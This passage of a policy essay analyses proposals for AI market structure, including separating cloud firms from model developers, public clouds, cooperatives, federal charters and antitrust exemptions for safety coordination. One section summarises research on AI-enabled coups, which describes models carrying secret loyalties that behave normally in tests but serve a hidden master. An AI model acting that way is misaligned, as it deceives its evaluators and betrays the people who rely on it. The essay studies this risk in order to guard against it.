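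The authors also suggest that rules could make competitors train a shared model by federated learning, in which participants keep their data to themselves. In the standard method, federated averaging, a coordinator sends every participant the same model. Participant k trains it on its own n_k examples and sends back the new weights, w_k, which are the numbers that determine the model's output. With K participants and n examples in total, the coordinator combines the results:

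w = (n_1/n) w_1 + (n_2/n) w_2 + … + (n_K/n) w_K.

If a firm with 3 million examples moves one weight to 0.8 and a firm with 1 million moves it to 0.4, the combined weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The coordinator then sends out the combined model for another round.

Averaging the weights of the current GPT and Claude models would be meaningless because the models have different designs and their weights don't correspond. To make averaging work, a rule would have to make OpenAI and Anthropic build one common model, which would end much of the competition that Narechania and Sitaraman want to protect.

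Compulsory joint training is more plausible for applications that already share a model. Each would contribute improvements from its own users, and the developer's application would get no private benefit from having the most traffic. But the developer would have to send its secret weights to other companies or find a way to train only a small add-on. Companies with the most users would have little reason to contribute good updates, and updates can reveal information about the data used to produce them. Sharing feedback records directly, as Zhang and Zhang propose, would not require a common model but would expose more personal information. Judge Mehta's order that Google share some search data is a more realistic precedent for AI than compulsory joint training.

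### Public options

A public option is a publicly provided good or service that coexists with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on Minneapolis, where the city's waste collection became more efficient after private collectors began to compete with it. For AI, they propose a public cloud for researchers and others whose goals differ from those of private companies, and public data for start-ups that can't match the data technology companies have collected.

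The public option that Narechania and Sitaraman describe would act as a ceiling on private prices, though their closing summary says it sets "a price floor". If a public cloud sells a unit for 6, a private provider that charges 10 for the same service will lose customers, provided the public cloud has room for them. A small public cloud with a long queue would help the researchers who got in but hardly affect private prices, and Narechania and Sitaraman expect only a marginal increase in competition. The government would also have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers as private providers.

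When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, the main American proposal was the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. They doubted it would be a true public option, because the plan allowed it to use commercial clouds and did not make clear whether the government would run the proposed supercomputer itself. If the programme mostly bought computing time from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would help researchers but also strengthen the oligopoly. Japan's plan for a supercomputer that AI companies could use was closer to what Narechania and Sitaraman wanted.

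Sitaraman and Karun Parek compared nine governments in *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025). The Economic Security Project's *Public Options* lists their four categories: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, fusion of state and company, and public options. The comparison shows that "public AI" often means paying or partnering with private firms. Some of these approaches are more likely than others to entrench monopolies, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

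Later Vanderbilt papers propose ways to get the hardware. According to the summary in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Joel Dodge argued in 2024 that the president's administration could acquire it under the Defense Production Act, and Ramzanali proposed turning data centres stranded by an AI crash into a public cloud. Buying after a crash could be much cheaper, but it depends on an event that may not happen, and old chips lose value quickly.

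### Cooperatives

A cooperative belongs to the customers, workers or producers who use it. Customers who own their supplier gain little by overcharging themselves, because any profit comes back to them. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures gave many turnpikes, canals, railroads and banks a monopoly, then restricted shareholders' voting rights so that customers who owned shares had more control.

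Narechania and Sitaraman propose a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and the government would own together. They also imagine people earning shares in a model by contributing data, or users governing a foundation model. The research cloud is the most practical of the three, since its members would be established institutions with similar needs. Paying for data with shares would require measuring how much each person's contribution improved the model, which is very difficult with billions of examples.

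Capital is a bigger problem, because a cooperative can't easily offer outside investors control in return for money, and a leading model or a large data centre costs billions. American rural electric cooperatives overcame a similar problem in the 1930s with federal loans. An AI cooperative would probably need the same kind of help, and would then depend on politicians' continued support.

### Industrial policy

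Narechania and Sitaraman apply industrial policy mainly to chips, where they worry most about scarcity and fragile supply. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to semiconductor programmes, partly to create at least two large clusters of advanced chip factories in the United States. Companies that receive the money must build or expand production there.

More factories don't necessarily mean more competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that the government had not committed to having different firms run the two clusters. They want officials to consider competition when they award grants, and to favour smaller and newer firms where possible. That preference conflicts with the goal of building advanced factories, because the firms most able to build them already dominate. In November 2024, the Commerce Department finalised an award of up to $6.6 billion to TSMC. The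 company's Arizona factories make the chip supply less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but they leave customers just as dependent on TSMC.

The government can also influence the AI market through its own purchases. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a draft White House memorandum that told agencies to buy AI in ways that promote competition and avoid dependence on one supplier. Purchasing conditions like these need no new regulator and could support interoperability before Congress acts. But they bind only companies that want government contracts, and an agency that needs the best model quickly may have few suppliers to choose from.

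## Reception and the question of concentrated power

In late October 2023, within weeks of the draft's release, Sitaraman's team briefed staff at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress on the plan, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. On November 8, Sitaraman took part in a Senate forum on AI hosted by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

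The best-known praise came from Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, at a Vanderbilt conference in June 2024. Khan called the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's work on AI "so enormously useful", according to Vanderbilt Law School's *FTC Chair Commends Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Initiative for Research*. She said it had taken 15 years for anyone even to discuss utility-style rules for the previous generation of internet companies. Her remarks were about the centre's AI research in general, not the article specifically. Khan was already an ally, and Narechania and Sitaraman cite her 2019 article on structural separation. Much of the later work that develops the plan comes from Sitaraman's own centre.

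The centre also commissioned a poll, which it published with the draft on October 10, 2023. The polling company SSRS questioned 1,006 people between September 8 and 11, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023) gives these results:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Prevent Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta from controlling the AI industry | 75% |
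| Break up the big AI companies | 68% |
| Regulate the big three cloud companies as public utilities | 76% |
| Run a public cloud that competes with them | 73% |
| Build a public cloud for AI researchers instead of paying big tech companies | 81% |
| Create a team of government AI experts | 77% |
| Use government experts instead of consultants and tech companies | 62% |

The press release paraphrases the poll questions, and some of the paraphrases include a reason to agree. For example, it describes the breakup proposal as splitting the companies "so that they don't control the entire sector". For the last proposal in the table, pollsters told respondents that outsourcing could help address "big government", and support was the lowest of the seven. The release mentions no counterarguments to the other proposals. The poll shows that people disliked the idea of a few companies controlling AI,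 but it doesn't show how many would still support these policies after hearing the case against them. The breakup question also differs from the article's plan, which would separate cloud companies from model developers but not split the developers into smaller rivals.

### Jayapal's charter framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a much broader plan on October 1, 2026. The National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, much as national banks do. In late November it was still a framework, not an introduced bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would handle the rest. Each charter would need reapproval after ten years.

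Chartered companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks. Their executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A high-risk system would have to pass tests in an isolated government facility before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown afterwards. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) compares the testing to the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

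The framework overlaps with the article mainly on separation:

| Issue | Narechania and Sitaraman | Jayapal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No general licence for AI companies | Federal charter for every AI company |
| Cloud and models | Separate owners | Separate owners |
| Chips and cloud | May stay together for now | Appears to count both as infrastructure |
| Models and other businesses | Developers may own applications | No search, social media, retail, banking or pharmaceuticals |
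| Terms of supply | Equal access, public prices, possible rate caps | Ban on exclusive bundling deals |
| Public role | Public cloud and data, cooperatives | Union and public-interest seats on boards, a tax on profits from data |
| Safety | Mostly outside the plan | Testing, approval and shutdown powers |

Jayapal has confirmed that the separation rule would affect Amazon, the largest employer of this kind in her district. When asked at an event on December 1, 2026, whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would, Saxena reported on December 4. Amazon sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service and also develops its own Nova models.

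Jayapal's proposed separation is stronger than the article's in two respects. She would ban cross-equity stakes, which would presumably force the cloud companies to sell their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. That would close the loophole that let railroads keep favouring coal companies whose shares they owned. She would also stop a model developer from owning a search engine or social network, so Google could not keep Gemini and its search engine in one company even if it sold its cloud business. This addresses the advantage a company gets from promoting its own model to its existing users, which would remain if only cloud and models were separated.

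The framework does not define "AI company", so a bank that trains its own fraud detector might need a charter, and might then be unable to remain a bank. A narrow definition would avoid this, but companies would try to arrange their businesses to fall outside it.

The early canal and railroad monopolies also held charters from legislatures. Narechania and Sitaraman recount that in the late nineteenth century, general incorporation laws became widespread, and antitrust law, federal utility regulation and cooperatives replaced charters as the means of controlling monopolies. Jayapal would bring back individual approval for the largest companies. Critics of the old charters complained that legislators gave them to the well connected, and a vote in Congress on each company's right to exist would invite the same lobbying.

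The similarities are not evidence that Narechania and Sitaraman influenced Jayapal. She introduced a bill to separate dominant online platforms from conflicting businesses in 2021, two years before their draft. In her 2026 op-ed for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, she shares their view that market structure contributes to other harms from AI, but does not mention their article.

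### Information, wealth and political power

Jayapal argues that a handful of billionaires control AI's future. Narechania and Sitaraman had made a related argument about democracy, in two parts.

If people get their news and answers from applications that rely on a few models, the developers of those models can influence which topics people hear about and how those topics are presented. A company might favour information that makes it money, and an individual who controls a company might have ideological aims. Neither has to lie, because a model that mentions one side's best arguments slightly more often could affect many conversations without any user noticing.

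The other part concerns money. Large companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on their own industry, and they can keep a proposal off the agenda before the public hears about it. Rich owners also have political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman cite political scientists, including Martin Gilens and Larry Bartels, for the claim that majority preferences have essentially no effect on American policy when the wealthy disagree. Other political scientists dispute the size of this effect, partly because rich and middle-class Americans want the same thing on most issues.

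The information argument has weakened as more developers have reached the frontier, although competitors can still share biases if they train on similar data. The argument about money depends less on the number of companies. Three successful developers can lobby together through a trade association, and their owners may be as rich as one monopolist would have been. Separation would help only modestly, because shareholders would own two companies instead of one and could keep most of their wealth. Price caps and public competition would do more, since they reduce the profits that pay for lobbying, but companies would lobby hardest against them.

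### Could the tools prevent a seizure of power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider a more extreme danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power outright instead of relying on officials to listen, as lobbyists do. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do their helpers' work, plotters need far fewer people to cooperate.

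Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A president or other leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves a hidden master when it matters. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

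The article's tools apply most directly to exclusive access. Separation would stop one company from controlling both a large share of the world's computing power and a leading model. A cloud company would have no model of its own to use in a plot, and a developer would have to rent computers from a company that might notice suspicious activity and cut off its access. Open access would help competitors catch up, and a public cloud could give universities and other institutions some computing power of their own.

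But a nondiscrimination rule covers only services that a company sells. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research doesn't violate the rule, because it refuses all customers equally. Regulators could require developers to share such models with outside institutions, but that would be a new duty, and it would be dangerous if the models could help people build weapons. It would be safer to give access only to a few public bodies with opposing interests, such as committees of Congress and independent testing institutes.

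Secret loyalties are harder to address with these tools, because the loyalty is in the model's weights and survives a change in who owns the data centre. Equal access could make the problem worse by spreading the compromised model to more ministries, banks and armed forces. Having several developers might help. If an army buys from three of them, a plotter who has corrupted one model controls only part of its systems. Narechania and Sitaraman make a similar point about national security when they warn that military reliance on a single model could have deadly effects, but they are thinking of errors rather than betrayal. Finding a hidden loyalty requires inspecting the model and its training, as well as good security against insiders, and none of their tools provides these.

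The tools offer the least protection against abuse by the state. A public cloud gives the government computing power that a president could misuse, unless the law requires the cloud to be managed independently. The powers in Jayapal's framework have the same weakness. Inspectors who can shut down an AI system could stop a company's plot, but a president who controlled the inspectors could threaten any company that refused an order.

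Public ownership raises the problem more sharply. Sen. Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the federal government half of the equity in each AI company it covers. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would choose members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would check company executives, but a party that controlled the White House and Congress might also control the commission. Courts, legislatures and rules on how officials may use AI matter more against this danger than market structure does.

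### Competition and safety

Several developers may be a safeguard against a seizure of power but a problem for safety. A company that tests a model for three months can lose customers to a competitor that tests for one. More developers also mean more places where something can go wrong. Suppose that each of n developers independently has the same chance p of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is

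1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, the total risk is about 3 percent with three developers and nearly 10 percent with ten, so fewer companies are safer. But a monopolist with a 3 percent chance of an accident would be as dangerous as the three developers combined, and nobody knows how market structure would change each developer's risk. A monopolist is under less pressure to rush, but it may become careless, especially if customers have nowhere else to go.

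Narechania and Sitaraman emphasise that a dominant firm can become careless. They imagine diagnostic software that dominates its market because its maker controls the best cancer data. Without competitors, the maker has little reason to invest in accuracy. They suggest only that more competition might also produce applications that are less biased or protect privacy better. This reasoning works best when the customer suffers from the fault and can notice it. A hospital will pay for fewer wrong diagnoses, but most customers will not pay extra to stop a model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition alone gives developers little reason to prevent such harm, so governments need safety rules whether or not the market is concentrated.

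Officials could inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, but they might find it much harder to punish one of the three. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on the same model, a regulator would hesitate to shut it down after a safety failure, even if the law allowed it. Interoperability would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because customers could move to another model while the regulator investigated.

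The tools also differ in how much they would encourage racing among AI developers. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would not add a new model developer. It might slow Gemini's development, since the cloud business could no longer pay for it. However, a developer that depends on outside investors may feel more pressure to release products quickly. Equal access to computing power and a large public cloud would make it cheaper to enter the race. A small public cloud for researchers would add little to the race, and researchers could use it to study safety.

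Concentration is also useful to regulators who want to prevent misuse because, as Narechania and Sitaraman note, all users depend on a few bottlenecks in the stack. If cloud providers or model developers were liable for what their customers do, those companies would have to screen their customers. Licences for users could limit access to people with training. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that both measures could raise barriers to entry, because large companies can afford compliance departments and a start-up may not get a licence in time.

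Liability also conflicts with the duty to serve everyone. A cloud provider that is liable for its customers' crimes will turn away customers who seem risky, and it can use risk as an excuse to turn away a competitor. Regulators could reduce this problem by writing the screening criteria and letting rejected customers appeal. Separation would also help, since a cloud company without its own models would have less reason to misuse the screening.

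### The argument over an antitrust exemption

In autumn 2026, the same conflict between competition and safety became a dispute over antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to people who pay for subscriptions.

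The case for an exemption starts from the danger a developer faces if it slows down alone. It may be willing to delay a risky model if its competitors do the same, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products is close to what the Sherman Act was written to prevent. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit must pay triple damages. The consumers built their complaint from public statements, which may not be enough to prove an agreement, but even a weak suit could lead lawyers to advise against useful safety talks.

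AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (October 7, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The Trump administration, whose politics are very different, similarly called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If exempted, the leading developers could agree on a pace that suited their own release schedules, or on safety standards that only they could afford to meet. With fewer new models competing, they could also charge more for the old ones.

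Some proposals are much narrower. Mills reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 with an exemption only for sharing information about threats. A developer that discovers how criminals get around its safeguards could warn its competitors, and customers would lose very little. Others doubt that any exemption is necessary. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already recognize genuine safety cooperation or whether agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance may be enough for sharing information about threats, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to delay models because it does not bind private plaintiffs or courts.

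Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before this dispute, but they cited a warning from Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, that when governments let companies regulate a new technology themselves, the companies develop standards that serve their collective private interests. His warning is a good reason to prefer a public rule on pace. If Congress required every developer to pass the same safety tests before releasing a powerful model, the companies would not need to agree on a delay, and the leaders could not choose the terms for everyone else. Such a law would take time, and developers in other countries might not follow it. If Congress wants to allow coordination sooner, it could limit an exemption to specific safety measures, require officials to approve each agreement, and make the exemption expire after a year or two. Agreements on prices and customers would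 remain illegal.
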